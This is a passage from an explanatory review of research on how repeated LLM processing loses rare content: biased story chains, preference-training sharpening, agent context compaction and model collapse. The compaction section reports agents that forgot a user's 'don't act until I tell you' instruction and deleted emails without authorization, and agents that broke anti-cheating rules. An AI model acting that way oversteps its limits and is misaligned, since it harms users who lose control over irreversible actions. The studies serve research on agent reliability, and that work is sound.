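The original story mentioned a man taking an old woman's bag, which could mean that he was helping her or robbing her. ChatGPT mostly gave ambiguous details like this a negative meaning, as people had. Good editing cannot explain this change, which is assimilation in the narrow sense and made the story darker rather than blander.

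Acerbi and Stubbersfield also used Kashima's story about a man and a woman. ChatGPT kept about 6 percentage points more of the details that fitted gender stereotypes than of the others. People had at first favored the details that contradicted the stereotypes and switched to the stereotypical ones later in the chain. ChatGPT favored the stereotypical ones from the first step, and most of the change happened in that step rather than building up along the chain.

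The small difference may also come from the plot. In the story, a wife cooks for a dinner party at which her husband hopes to win a promotion, and she goes out for drinks with friends beforehand. The dinner fits the stereotype and is also the main event. A version in which the husband cooks would help separate the two explanations. Acerbi and Stubbersfield attribute the model's preferences to its training text, but they did not test this explanation. They also warn that their results may not apply to later models.

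### Viewpoints and pictures

The form of a text can become more conventional too. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote a balanced account of three views on how organizations should use personal data. They attributed each view to people who hold it and said that every approach has drawbacks. After 100 steps, the texts more often presented a framework. For instance, a sentence that began "some observers suggest" might become one of three "pillars" of good data management.

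On average, only 0.91 of the three perspectives remained, and the share of texts that acknowledged a trade-off fell from 100% to 59%. Words associated with frameworks became 74% more frequent per 100 words, but shortening a text by 43% while keeping all of these words would produce the same increase. The numbered lists are clearer evidence of a new form, since the original had none and the final texts averaged 1.13.

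A language model also rated each text from 1, for viewpoints that people hold, to 5, for an analytical framework. The average rose from 1.33 to 3.29. The final ratings had a standard deviation of 1.88, close to the maximum of about 1.98 possible with that average, so most chains must have ended near 1 or 5 rather than in between, with somewhat more than half as frameworks and the rest still close to the original form.

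The advocacy ratings also varied. They averaged 1.88 on a scale where 5 means openly prescriptive, and Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that the chains reorganized the debate without taking a side. But the standard deviation was 1.46. If three quarters of the texts scored 1 and the rest averaged about 4.3, the mean and standard deviation would be nearly the same. A substantial minority of chains may therefore have produced prescriptive texts.

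Convergence was more dramatic with pictures. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) had one model draw a picture from a prompt and another describe it in at most 50 words, then used the description as the next prompt. They ran 700 of these loops, one for each combination of 100 varied starting prompts and seven temperatures, for 100 rounds each.

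One loop began with a prime minister studying documents about a fragile peace deal, moved on to people reading in a library, and ended in a luxurious red room. Across all the loops, the final descriptions fell into 12 groups, such as stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, palatial interiors and city streets at night. Hintze and colleagues call the results "visual elevator music". Other combinations of models, four of each kind, also produced clusters of similar pictures.

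The number 12 makes the results look more uniform than they are. Some groups are as broad as "sports and action imagery" or domestic scenes and food. When the researchers grouped the results for each temperature separately, they found between 14 and 20 groups, and combining all the results cannot have reduced their variety. The method seems to divide the pictures roughly rather than count distinct destinations.

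The setup also encouraged the models to invent details. Each model had to fill large gaps, because a drawing cannot show most of a peace deal and 50 words cannot fully describe a drawing. The instruction asked for "vivid, artistic terms", which may favor storms and dramatic light. According to the theory of iterated memory, a consistent tendency like this changes where a chain ends, even when the tendency is unrelated to what the members expect to see.

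Hintze and colleagues suspect that the motifs reflect the models' training pictures, perhaps because these included many tourist and stock photographs, but they did not test this by varying the training data. If they are right, a picture can be typical of the training data and extreme compared with everyday life. Few buildings are palaces and few days are stormy, but palaces and storms are common subjects for striking photographs. A model's default may come from what people choose to record, which differs from what usually happens.

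### How much freedom the task allows

The instruction strongly affects how far a chain moves. Perez and colleagues ran 50-step chains with six models from 2023 and 2024, telling them to rephrase a text without changing its meaning, to take inspiration from it, or to continue it. They measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long the texts were. For each property, they calculated the strength of the attractor, which is the value that chains tend to move toward. A strength of 1 means that all differences between the starting texts disappear.

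Attraction was strongest when the model continued a text and weakest when it rephrased one. This makes sense because a model that must preserve the meaning has less room to follow its own tendencies. Raising the temperature strengthened the attraction when the model rephrased a text or took inspiration from it, but not when it continued one and already had a lot of freedom.

Toxicity had the strongest attractors and quickly fell close to zero. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B shortened texts on average, while GPT-4o mini and Mixtral 8x7B lengthened them. A chain can therefore move toward one model's typical output without becoming more typical of human writing.

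Some differences between models appeared only after repeated steps. When taking inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B's writing was less toxic than Llama 3 8B's at first, but after nine steps Llama's was much less toxic. Unlike with the ChatGPT summaries of Kashima's story, a single step was not enough to predict the outcome of these chains.

In every combination of model, task and property, s was small enough for the chain to converge, so none showed the growing differences that would count as general exaggeration. But this method produces attractors rather easily. If a chain gave every text a random positivity score, s would be about 0, and the formula would give a perfect attractor at the average score. This can mislead, as with the two Llama 3 models, whose texts gathered around two different levels of positivity. An average between those levels describes few of the actual texts.

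### Why the default is often familiar

Training on text leads a model to assign higher probabilities to common phrases and ideas by default. Later training can strengthen this tendency. Developers commonly show raters two answers to the same request, ask which is better, and adjust the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. A penalty keeps the model from changing too much from its earlier version, called the base model.

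Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters reward familiar text even when it is no more correct. They describe the reward for an answer as

reward = quality + α log p + noise,

where p is the answer's probability under the base model and α measures the raters' preference for typical text. The noise term is the same for every answer to a given request, so it cancels out of the result. If β is the strength of the penalty for departing from the base model, the best strategy for the new model is to give each answer a probability proportional to

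p^γ × exp(quality / β), where γ = 1 + α/β.

Among answers of equal quality, the second factor is the same for all and cancels out, leaving the base model's probability raised to the power γ. This has the same effect as sampling at a temperature of 1/γ. Suppose the base model places 70% of weddings in churches, 25% in gardens and 5% in barns, and the raters consider all three equally good. If α equals β, γ is 2, and the raters' slight preference for the familiar changes the shares to about 88%, 11% and 0.5%.

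This sharpening is built into the model, so setting the temperature to 1 does not undo it. Ghafouri and Ferrara used that setting, but their model may still have favored its most familiar answers.

To test for the preference, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers that people had rated as equally correct and compared their helpfulness ratings. They estimated how typical each answer was from its probability under two base models. An answer that was one standard deviation more typical than the other had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of being rated more helpful. In four other datasets, the preferred answer was the more probable one in roughly 52% to 62% of pairs. These results are weaker evidence because Zhang and colleagues could not match the answers for correctness, and GPT-4 supplied the ratings in one dataset.

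Equally correct answers can still differ in quality, however, and a clumsy or confused answer can be both correct and improbable. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier findings that the quality of generated text falls when its probability is very high or very low. Some of what Zhang and colleagues measured may therefore be a reasonable preference for clear writing. Training on that preference would still make common answers more common.

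Other evidence points to this stage of training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes research in which models kept their variety after training on example answers but lost it after training on preferences. For 40% to 79% of the questions in one test, the preference-trained models' answers all had essentially the same meaning.

Preference training cannot explain every default, though. Perez and colleagues compared two models with their base versions, and the base versions also had attractors. The later training strengthened the attraction toward low toxicity but weakened it for reading difficulty. It also shifted some attractors, making texts shorter and harder to read.

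The formula helps explain why a model can copy an unusual surname and still tend toward a conventional tone. Only one spelling of the surname is correct, so quality determines the choice. Many tones may seem equally good, so a small bias toward familiar text can determine which one the model uses. Open-ended tasks involve more choices like tone, which fits Perez and colleagues' finding that attractors are stronger in those tasks.

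Models can often still produce less familiar answers, even when they favor typical ones. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model to name a US state, it kept naming a few, such as California and Texas. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for several states with their probabilities, its answers on average closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of training text. The same method made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as a direct request did. In a chain, it might bring back a wider range of tones or images, but it could not recover a fact that an earlier message had left out.

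## What do AI agents lose when they repeatedly summarize their own work?

An agent that summarizes its own history has to choose what to keep before it has done the rest of the work, so it may not know what it will need, even though it is writing for itself. Afterwards, it usually has only the summary to work from.

### How compaction works

*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that most popular coding agents share. A program keeps a history that begins with standing instructions and the user's request. It sends this history to the model and carries out the action in the model's reply, such as reading a file or running a test. It then adds the result to the history and sends the whole history again. A single request can take dozens of rounds.

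When the history fills most of the context window, the model's limit on input, the program has a model replace it with a summary. When the history grows too long again, it consists of that first summary and the work done since, so the second summary depends on the first for everything that happened before it.

Agents often keep the full history on disk, so a program could write every summary from the original. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that turning 800,000 tokens of history into a 100,000-token summary with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes for the writing alone. They assume a fresh summary for every user query, but an agent could limit this to when it compacts its context. A long session eventually outgrows the model's context window, however, so no single call can read all of it. OpenAI's coding agent Codex shows users a warning that "long threads and multiple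 compactions can cause the model to be less accurate".

### Which instructions disappear

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Jeanne Salle, Hardik Bhatnagar and colleagues had agents rebuild existing command-line programs from scratch. The first message contained three rules against cheating: the agent must not copy the original program or use the internet, and it must write its own implementation instead of a wrapper around the original. After a compaction, the agent could see these rules only if they were in the summary. The summarizing prompt included an instruction to list constraints that should persist.

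On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth, 2.41 from the fifteenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth. The models differed widely:

| Model | Average number of rules missing | Summaries missing all three | Compactions per run at the lowest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% | 27.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% | 15.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% | 4.9 |

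The last column, which averages over several benchmarks, suggests that some of the rise in the average may reflect which models are still in the count, in addition to rules disappearing within each run. Claude compacted least often and kept the most rules, so the later summaries must come mostly from the two GPT models. Few runs lasted beyond the 28th compaction, so the figure for the 30th is less reliable.

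Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had stated 269 constraints before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of these constraints. It dropped only 6.2% of the feature requirements, such as a warning that the program should display, but it dropped 35.9% of the instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8% of the exclusions, such as a file the agent should leave alone. When a second model judged the same summaries, the overall loss was 24.5% instead of 19%, but feature requirements still had the lowest loss.

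In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found much heavier losses from a single compaction. They added one instruction, such as to draft emails but never send them, to the first message of a history usually about 100,000 tokens long. On average, only 17% of the instructions survived.

That average combines very different methods. One kept only the last five turns, so it could hardly preserve an instruction from the first, and another used a small classifier to delete words. Both kept almost none of the instructions. Summaries by open-weight models, which anyone can download, kept about 9% of them, while those by OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, written from histories about twice as long, kept about 50%. GPT-5.4-mini's results ranged from 7% to 98%, depending on the prompt and the type of history. The lowest came from histories that the researchers made by joining many separate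 chatbot conversations. A summarizer could easily treat an instruction in the first conversation as out of date, even though it began with "For the rest of this session".

The methods did not do much better with real instructions. No method kept more than 28.6% of the 126 constraints that Wang and colleagues found in software developers' own requests. This was probably partly because the summaries typically ran to only a few hundred tokens. When the researchers cut the history from 100,000 tokens to 10,000, up to about 90% of the instructions survived in one set of agent histories, although the summaries were nearly as long as before. The longer histories had ten times as much material to fit into roughly the same space.

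An instruction's position also affected whether it survived. With one summarizer, 36% of instructions in the first user message survived, compared with 57% in the middle one and 80% in the last. Repeating an instruction helped, especially over the first ten repetitions. Calling it important also helped, but emphasis alone never guaranteed that it would survive.

### Does losing a rule change what the agent does?

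Wang and colleagues based another experiment on a reported incident in which an agent deleted a user's emails after the user told it to confirm before acting. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and added "don't act until I tell you to". After a compaction, they told the agent to continue, using a scripted message that did not authorize any deletions. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted emails before the compaction, but it deleted some afterwards in 30.

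The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had dropped the instruction (37%), and in 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it (8%). The sessions combined 20 random starts with five wordings of the message to continue, so they are probably not 100 independent trials. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that losing the instruction was a major cause of the deletions.

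In the program-rebuilding tasks, the link between dropping a rule from a summary and breaking it is much weaker. Salle and colleagues found that agents broke a rule between one summary and the next in 0.6% of cases where the summary had dropped the rule and 0.3% where it had kept it. In the real coding sessions, agents violated 29% of the dropped constraints that became relevant again, compared with 19% of the preserved ones. Both differences could easily be due to chance. When Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule, it usually did so before its first compaction, so forgetting cannot explain most of its violations.

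The two studies may differ because their rules forbade different kinds of actions. An agent cleaning up an inbox will naturally delete emails unless something stops it, but an agent writing a file manager may never try to use the internet, even if it has forgotten the ban.

Task scores also don't reliably show what a summary has lost. Salle and colleagues varied how early compaction began, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed, and GPT-5.4 did no worse even in runs with 16 or more compactions. Only GPT-5.3-Codex clearly did worse, scoring 0.38 instead of about 0.60 at reproducing research papers when compaction began earliest. Scores probably held steady because these tasks have a fixed goal and the agent's code remains on disk, where the agent can reread anything it has forgotten writing.

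Compaction can even help. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 gained 6.4 percentage points with compaction on one benchmark for agents that work with data. But in a group of weaker agents that tended to stop too early, the share of long, repetitive runs rose from 11% to 23%.

Compaction can hurt agents even when they can look things up again. In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 147 tasks in simulated phone and office apps, where they could repeat any query. Agents succeeded less often as the space for history shrank, and they sometimes failed tasks they had previously solved reliably. The researchers also restarted agents from the same point with and without a new summary. Those with the summary attempted more actions that the app rejected and repeated more of their earlier actions.

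At three of the four space limits, keeping the most recent messages and deleting the rest worked as well as summarizing. Summaries did better only at the tightest limit, with a success rate of 73% compared with 42%. Min and colleagues suggest that a summary can preserve the facts but obscure where the agent is in the task, including whether it has finished.

### When unusual rules turn into defaults

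Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, tested whether rules that go against common practice survive repeated summarization. They worked 20 such rules into a simulated project conversation of 88 turns. One set a limit of seven retries instead of the usual three, and another banned Redis, a popular tool for temporary data storage. An AI model summarized the conversation, more work followed, and the model summarized again. Averaged over five runs, 91% of the rules survived one round, 62% survived two and 46% survived three.

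The summaries also became more compressed, from 1/9 the length of the full text after one round to 1/31 after three. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of repeated summarizing from that of having less space. A single summary at 1/31 the length would have helped separate the two effects.

According to Zahn and Chana, the model confidently used common defaults in place of the missing rules. In another test, they asked it directly about facts that a summary might have lost, and it answered that it did not know for 12 of 20 questions and gave no wrong answers. A direct question reveals that information is missing, but an agent that has to choose a retry limit can pick three without detecting that the rule is gone.

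The project thus becomes more typical when a summary omits an unusual rule and the agent makes a reasonable guess in its place, much as the alarm story gained an ordinary fire. But the experiment doesn't show that unusual rules disappear more often than ordinary ones, because all 20 rules were unusual. If a summary dropped a rule that matched common practice, the agent would probably follow it anyway, so nobody would notice the omission.

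The paper lists Zahn as an independent researcher, but its contact address is at Coretx, apparently a company, and it promotes a storage system that the two researchers designed. They may therefore have a commercial interest in showing that summaries fail. Their headline claim that compaction destroys 60% of facts also looks doubtful, because it is based on those 20 questions, after a 37-fold compression that left 40% of the answers intact. When they repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model answered none correctly at 5-fold, 10-fold or 20-fold compression. The result about project rules is better supported because it comes from five runs.

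### What no summary can guarantee

An agent that summarizes its work has to guess what will matter later. Chai, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *KVMEM* that if two different histories produce the same summary, an agent with only that summary can't tell which one happened, whatever it is later asked. This is a special case of the data-processing inequality.

Tirmazi and colleagues work out how long a summary has to be by comparing it to a message between two people. One person reads the history and sends a single message to the other, who is later asked a question and cannot write back. The shortest message that lets the second person answer within a given error rate is also the shortest possible summary, so the researchers can apply known results about communication to compaction.

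For example, suppose an agent has listed the software packages that a project uses, and the user later asks whether any of them are on a list of packages with security flaws. That list could consist of any single package, so a summary that always gives the right answer must identify the project's packages exactly. For N packages with names of m bits each, this takes at least

N × (m − log₂ N) bits.

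With 500 packages and 40-bit names, the minimum is about 15,500 bits, compared with 20,000 for the plain list, so even a perfect summary could save at most about 22%. An agent that knew the question in advance could store just one bit, for yes or no.

Actual summaries can fall far short of this limit. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service 15,000 items and told it that later questions would only be about whether a particular item was among them. The answers were close to random guesses. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for such questions, made substantially fewer errors in the same space.

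Coding agents, however, forgot three rules because their summaries left them out. The rules fit into a few dozen words and the summaries had room for them, so a lack of space can't explain the omission.

### Rarity, relevance or the lack of another copy?

Rarity explains little of this pattern. A ban on using the internet is not an unusual instruction, but it was missing from 1,309 of the 1,660 summaries in one set that Salle and colleagues examined. Feature requirements, which are often unique to a project, mostly survived.

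Relevance to the next step fits better. Agents are prompted to summarize whatever they need to continue, and they can continue without knowing what they must not do. Salle and colleagues suggest this explanation. Recent instructions survive better, which also fits, although Wang and colleagues attribute that to their being closer to the request for a summary.

When an instruction is repeated elsewhere in the history, the summarizer has another chance to pick it up. For instance, keeping only the last five turns preserved 17.5% of the real constraints in developers' requests, because some agents had restated them while working. The agent can also recover what the summary omits if there is a copy outside the history, such as in finished code.

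Feature requirements usually have both advantages, since they describe what to build next and leave traces in the code. An experiment could separate the two by comparing a feature the agent is about to start, which has no code yet, with a working rule that is also in a project file. If relevance matters more, the feature should survive in the summary more often. Present evidence favors low relevance as the main reason a summary omits something, and the omission is harder to repair when no other copy exists.

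### Remedies

The best-tested remedy for lost instructions is to store them separately from the summary. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and copy any lasting instruction to a list, which the program added after every summary. The list kept between 90% and 95% of the instructions, depending on the type of history. In the joined chatbot conversations, they also tried adding a sentence to the summarizing prompt that told the model to preserve every such instruction. This helped, but retention stayed below 40%.

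Exact storage does the same for facts. Zahn and Chana's system saves each fact as a database entry, and a model turns a question into the key needed to find it. The system found the right entry whenever the question used standard wording, but failed 20% of the time when the wording was unusual. An agent may also fail to look up a rule if it has forgotten that the rule exists.

That may be why giving agents access to the original history has had mixed results. When Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file and told the agent where to find it, scores did not improve, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. But in Liu's text games, notes written from the full record recovered most of the lost information. Liu's agents used the record each time they wrote a note, whereas an agent with a saved file has to decide to open it.

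Chai and colleagues' system removes that decision by storing the model's internal representation of everything it has read and automatically retrieving the parts that seem relevant at each step. On a set of long programming tasks, this raised the success rate from 43.8% with ordinary compaction to 48.4%.

Other designs avoid summarizing earlier summaries. *ConCise* (2026) describes an agent that adds its conclusions from each round of research to a list and never rewrites them, so they cannot deteriorate, but the list keeps growing. *CliffCompaction* (2026) preserves recent material as exactly as possible and discards everything from before the previous compaction. Older knowledge survives only where it has shaped the agent's more recent work. That may be enough for a programming task, but the agent could easily lose a rule that the user stated once at the start.

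Even an agent that still has an instruction may not follow it. In the first message after compaction, Wang and colleagues repeated the ban on deleting emails, but the agent still deleted some in 13 of 100 sessions. If an action would be hard to undo, it is safer to withhold the function that performs it, such as delete, until the user has confirmed.

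## What happens to rare content when models are trained on model output?

If an agent's summary omits a rule, the omission affects only the current task, and the agent may still find the rule in a saved file. Omissions from training data are more serious because they can affect anything the next model writes. Researchers usually study these omissions in chains where each model learns only, or almost only, from an earlier model's text. Such chains are an extreme case, since real training sets normally also include human text, but they make the losses easier to measure.

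### One generation, step by step

Suppose a developer has 50,000 news reports written by journalists. The developer fine-tunes a general-purpose model on them, which means briefly continuing its training on a small, specialized collection. The developer then gives the model the opening words of each report and has it write the rest, producing 50,000 new reports. The developer discards the journalists' reports and fine-tunes a second model on the new ones. The second model then writes the reports used to train the third, and so on.

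How quickly rare events disappear depends partly on how the software picks words. Many developers lower the temperature, and many also use nucleus sampling, which picks only from the most probable tokens, up to a combined probability such as 95%. If 70% of weddings take place in churches, 25% in gardens and 5% in barns, churches and gardens add up to 95%, so the software never picks a barn. This cutoff removes barns in one generation, even if the model has learned their frequency exactly, whereas a temperature of 0.8 takes several generations to make them very rare.

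The developer also has to decide which model to fine-tune. If the developer starts from the same general-purpose model (the base model) each time, only texts pass from one generation to the next. Every generation then has the same starting point, as in Griffiths and Kalish's theory, where all learners begin with the same expectations. If the developer instead keeps fine-tuning the latest model, changes to its parameters accumulate too.

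Finally, the prompts can bring human text back into the chain. If every generation starts from the journalists' opening words, a report that begins "The couple married in a barn" keeps the detail about the barn, whatever the model would have written by itself.

### Early and late collapse

The best-known account of these chains is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024). It defines model collapse as a degenerative process in which models' output pollutes the training data of the next generation of models, which then "mis-perceive reality". In early collapse, a model begins to lose information about the tails of the original distribution. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original distribution and often varies much less.

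"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" traces collapse to three kinds of error. Statistical error comes from having a limited number of examples, as when a thousand reports happen not to mention a goat, and it disappears with unlimited data. Expressivity error arises when a model can't represent the true distribution. If half of all weddings have about 10 guests and half have about 100, a model that can only represent a single bell curve will center it on 55, even though no wedding is near that size. Approximation error comes from the learning procedure itself, and can remain even with unlimited data and a flexible model. The last two can add false content as well as remove rare content.

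Shumailov and colleagues prove that collapse is inevitable in a simple case. Each generation estimates the mean and variance of a bell curve from a fixed number of examples, then draws new examples from the estimated curve. The variance eventually shrinks to zero with probability 1, and the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. With 100 examples per generation, the variance in a typical chain halves about every 70 generations, but with a million it takes about 700,000. The proof therefore gives little reason to expect noticeable narrowing within ten generations if each one has plenty of data.

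For their language-model experiment, Shumailov and colleagues used OPT-125m, a small Meta model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, divided the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. They then trained the next model on these continuations, and ran each version of the experiment five times.

The researchers measured perplexity on human text, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each point, so lower is better. Perplexity was 115 before any fine-tuning. When the researchers kept none of the original data, it rose from 20 to 28 over the generations. When they added a random 10% of the original data in each generation, performance fell only slightly. Even without any original data, the later models predicted the human text far better than the model had before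 fine-tuning, so they retained much of what they had learned.

The samples look worse than you would expect from these scores. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the first model wrote about Revival architecture, the fifth-generation model listed languages, and the ninth listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Each item in such a list is easy to predict from the one before, but the passage isn't typical of an encyclopedia. Text can therefore become more probable to a model without becoming more typical of human writing. Penalizing repetition made the problem worse, doubling perplexity compared with the original.

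Over the generations, the models wrote more text to which the original model assigned high probability. They also wrote more text that the original model would almost never have produced, which Shumailov and colleagues attribute to accumulated errors. The chain therefore lost some of the original rare content but added unusual text that came from mistakes, so counting unusual sentences could miss the loss altogether.

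The experiment does not isolate the chance losses in the theory, because the models did not sample words at random. They used beam search, which kept the five most probable partial continuations at each step and returned the most probable result. This favors probable text from the start, much as a low temperature does. Perplexity also averages over all kinds of text, so it can't show which rare facts or phrases disappeared.

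In 2024, Yanzhu Guo and colleagues showed that training on synthetic text reduces the diversity of vocabulary, sentence structure and meaning across generations, according to *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026). The same year, Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues described collapse as a change in scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's error to the amount of training data. Collapse cuts off the tail of a distribution instead of thinning it evenly, according to the summary of that work in *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026). If barn weddings were only half as common as they should be, a developer could get enough of them by collecting twice as much text, but if they are absent, more text of the same kind will not help.

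Researchers have since used "model collapse" to mean different things, and Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight definitions in 2025. Much of the newer research addresses more specific questions, such as which forms disappear first and whether common ones gain more than their share.

### Which forms disappear first?

The most detailed study of the order in which models lose content is *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (May 2026), by Dongxin Guo, Jikun Wu and Siu Ming Yiu. They ran chains of ten generations with two roughly seven-billion-parameter models from 2023, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. The chains began with 50,000 passages of human text. In each generation, the latest model wrote 50,000 continuations of short prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned the base model on those continuations. They repeated each condition five times.

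They used a parser, a program that analyzes grammar, to find 50 kinds of sentence construction, and measured diversity as entropy,

D = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c),

where p(c) is the share of construction c. A construction with a share of 1% contributes about 0.066 bits to the total. If its share falls to 0.25%, it contributes 0.022 bits, or about a third as much.

By the tenth generation, the rarest quarter of constructions in the LLaMA-2 chains retained 32% of their original entropy, a measure of variety, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. This doesn't mean that 68% of the rare constructions vanished. The parser makes more mistakes with rare constructions, but the researchers estimate that correcting for this would raise the 32% only to about 39%.

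The researchers also recorded the last generation in which each construction kept more than half of its entropy:

| Construction | Example | Last generation above half |
|---|---|---|
| Simple transitive | "The goat set off the alarm." | 10 |
| Passive | "The alarm was set off by a goat." | 9 |
| Cleft | "It was the goat that set off the alarm." | 4 |
| Left-dislocation | "That goat, it set off the alarm." | 4 |
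| Rhetorical question | "Who lets a goat into a town hall?" | 3 |
| Quotative inversion | "'It was the goat,' said the mayor." | 2 |

The correlation between a construction's frequency (on a logarithmic scale) and how long it survived was 0.73, so frequency accounts for roughly half of the variation. Guo, Wu and Yiu also suggest that language models may handle context less reliably than grammar, which would affect constructions such as clefts and rhetorical questions that only make sense in a suitable context. These constructions are also rare, however, so the experiment can't easily separate the two explanations. Comparing equally common constructions, some of which depend on context, would be a better test.

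Chance probably does not explain most of this pattern. A construction that appears in one passage in a thousand would be in about 50 of the 50,000 passages, and the probability of losing all 50 at once by chance is practically zero. The five runs also became more alike over the generations, whereas chance should have made them diverge.

The sampling settings are harder to rule out as a cause of the loss. The models generated text at a temperature of 0.8 with nucleus sampling at 95%, and both settings suppress rare choices. At a temperature of 1, the LLaMA-2 chains ended with 3.52 bits of construction diversity, compared with 3.14 at 0.8 and 2.61 at 0.5. The researchers appear to have kept the 95% cutoff throughout, so some of the loss at a temperature of 1 could also come from sampling. A run without the cutoff would help show how much of the loss comes from training.

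### From "wrung" to "wringed"

The models also began to give irregular verbs regular endings. For a set of 200 English verbs, half regular and half irregular, the share of regular forms rose from 62% to 87% in the LLaMA-2 chains and reached 84% in the Mistral chains. Rare verbs changed first. "Wrung" had become "wringed" by the third generation, while "went" lasted until around the tenth, when one model wrote "He goed to the store and bought groceries." The share of regular forms also rose in German, from 48% to 70%, and in Turkish, from 71% to 91%.

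If a collection contains "wrung" three times, a model may fail to write it by chance, but that would not produce "wringed", which can only appear if the model extends the pattern of other verbs. This is assimilation in the narrow sense, because a form changes to fit a general expectation. "Wringed" is much rarer in ordinary English than "wrung", so the "-ed" pattern is what becomes more common, rather than a typical word.

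Temperature explains only part of the change. At a temperature of 1, the regular share still rose to 81%, an increase about three quarters as large as at 0.8. All five main runs ended between 85% and 89%, so the models share a strong tendency toward regular forms. It is surprising that models that have already learned "went" at the start of each generation come to write "goed", and a replication with newer models would be valuable.

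The chains did not become steadily simpler, though. Guo, Wu and Yiu measured whether sentences with similar meanings also had similar structures. For example, "The mayor sent a letter to the farmer" and "A guest handed a ring to the groom" have the same roles in the same order. The consistency score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. The researchers consider this rise and fall their best evidence for the theory of iterated learning, because ordinary collapse should only make the score fall.

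The initial rise might reflect the removal of untidy human sentences. To test this, the researchers started another chain with artificial text that followed perfectly regular rules. Its score rose from 0.52 to 0.54, then fell to 0.33. Final scores in repeated runs differed by up to 0.04, so a rise of 0.02 only weakly supports their interpretation. The similar final scores of 0.31 and 0.33 are more convincing, since they suggest that chains starting from very different text move toward the same state.

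### Do these losses match human learning?

*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* compares the order of loss with data from a 2016 paper by Emily Morgan and Roger Levy on how people make variable language more regular. It reports an R² of 0.94 between models and people. R² is the share of variation that a fitted line or curve accounts for, so 0.94 would mean a very close match.

However, the graph's caption gives the same 0.94 for the line fitted to the models' data. If the caption is right, the figure shows only that the models' loss follows a straight line when frequency is on a logarithmic scale. The slopes are better evidence of similarity, because two groups can each fit a line perfectly even if one line rises and the other falls. The slopes are fairly close, at −8.0 for the models and −7.2 for the human data.

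No parallel experiment tested people with the same texts, amount of material or number of generations. Guo, Wu and Yiu acknowledge this, and they describe the link to the Bayesian theory as a structural correspondence, not a mathematical equivalence. The similar slopes could have a shared cause, but another process that removes rare forms first might also produce them.

Their evidence from word frequencies is more doubtful. In ordinary text, the frequency f of a word falls with its rank r approximately as

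f(r) ∝ r^(−α),

a pattern called Zipf's law. The exponent α is close to 1 in human writing. In the LLaMA-2 chains it fell from 1.07 to 0.82, and the researchers interpret this as narrowing. But a lower exponent makes the curve flatter. With an exponent of 1.07, the most common word is about 1,600 times as frequent as the thousandth, while with 0.82 it is only about 290 times as frequent. Taken literally, the two fitted curves imply that the hundred most common words fell from about 57% of the text to 30%. That would be a loss for the typical words.

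Myakala and colleagues, who designed a test for synthetic text in training collections, expect the curve to become steeper when the tail disappears, but they did not test this on text from repeated training. Whether the curve steepens or flattens may depend on which part of it a researcher fits and on what happens to moderately common words. Either way, a falling exponent by itself is poor evidence of narrowing.

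The number of different words is easier to interpret, and it fell by half, from 28,412 to 14,209. Chance may explain some of this drop, though it doesn't explain the loss of constructions, because a word that occurs only once has an 84% chance of disappearing within ten generations even if each model learns every word's frequency exactly.

### Forecasting losses from a single generation

Running a whole chain to see what it loses takes a lot of computation. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) try to forecast the loss by using separate tests of a single generation. Their models learned points on a plane or small pictures of clothing, not language, and each training set had only 128 examples. Each round mixed fresh, real examples with output from the previous model.

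The method treats the number of rare examples in a training set as the state of the chain. The researchers train many models for a single round, measure how each starting number affects the next, and combine the results:

R = μ P₀ P₁ … P₅ h.

Here μ gives the probability of each starting number, each P gives the probabilities of moving from one number to another in a round, and h is the chance that a model trained on a given number fails. R is the risk of failure after six rounds.

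In a simplified example, a collection either contains barn weddings or has none. Suppose that a collection with barn weddings loses all of them in 20% of rounds, and that fresh human reports restore them to a collection without any in 30% of rounds. If the collection starts with barn weddings, we can calculate its chance of having none without running the rounds. The chance is 20% after one round, 30% after two and 39% after six.

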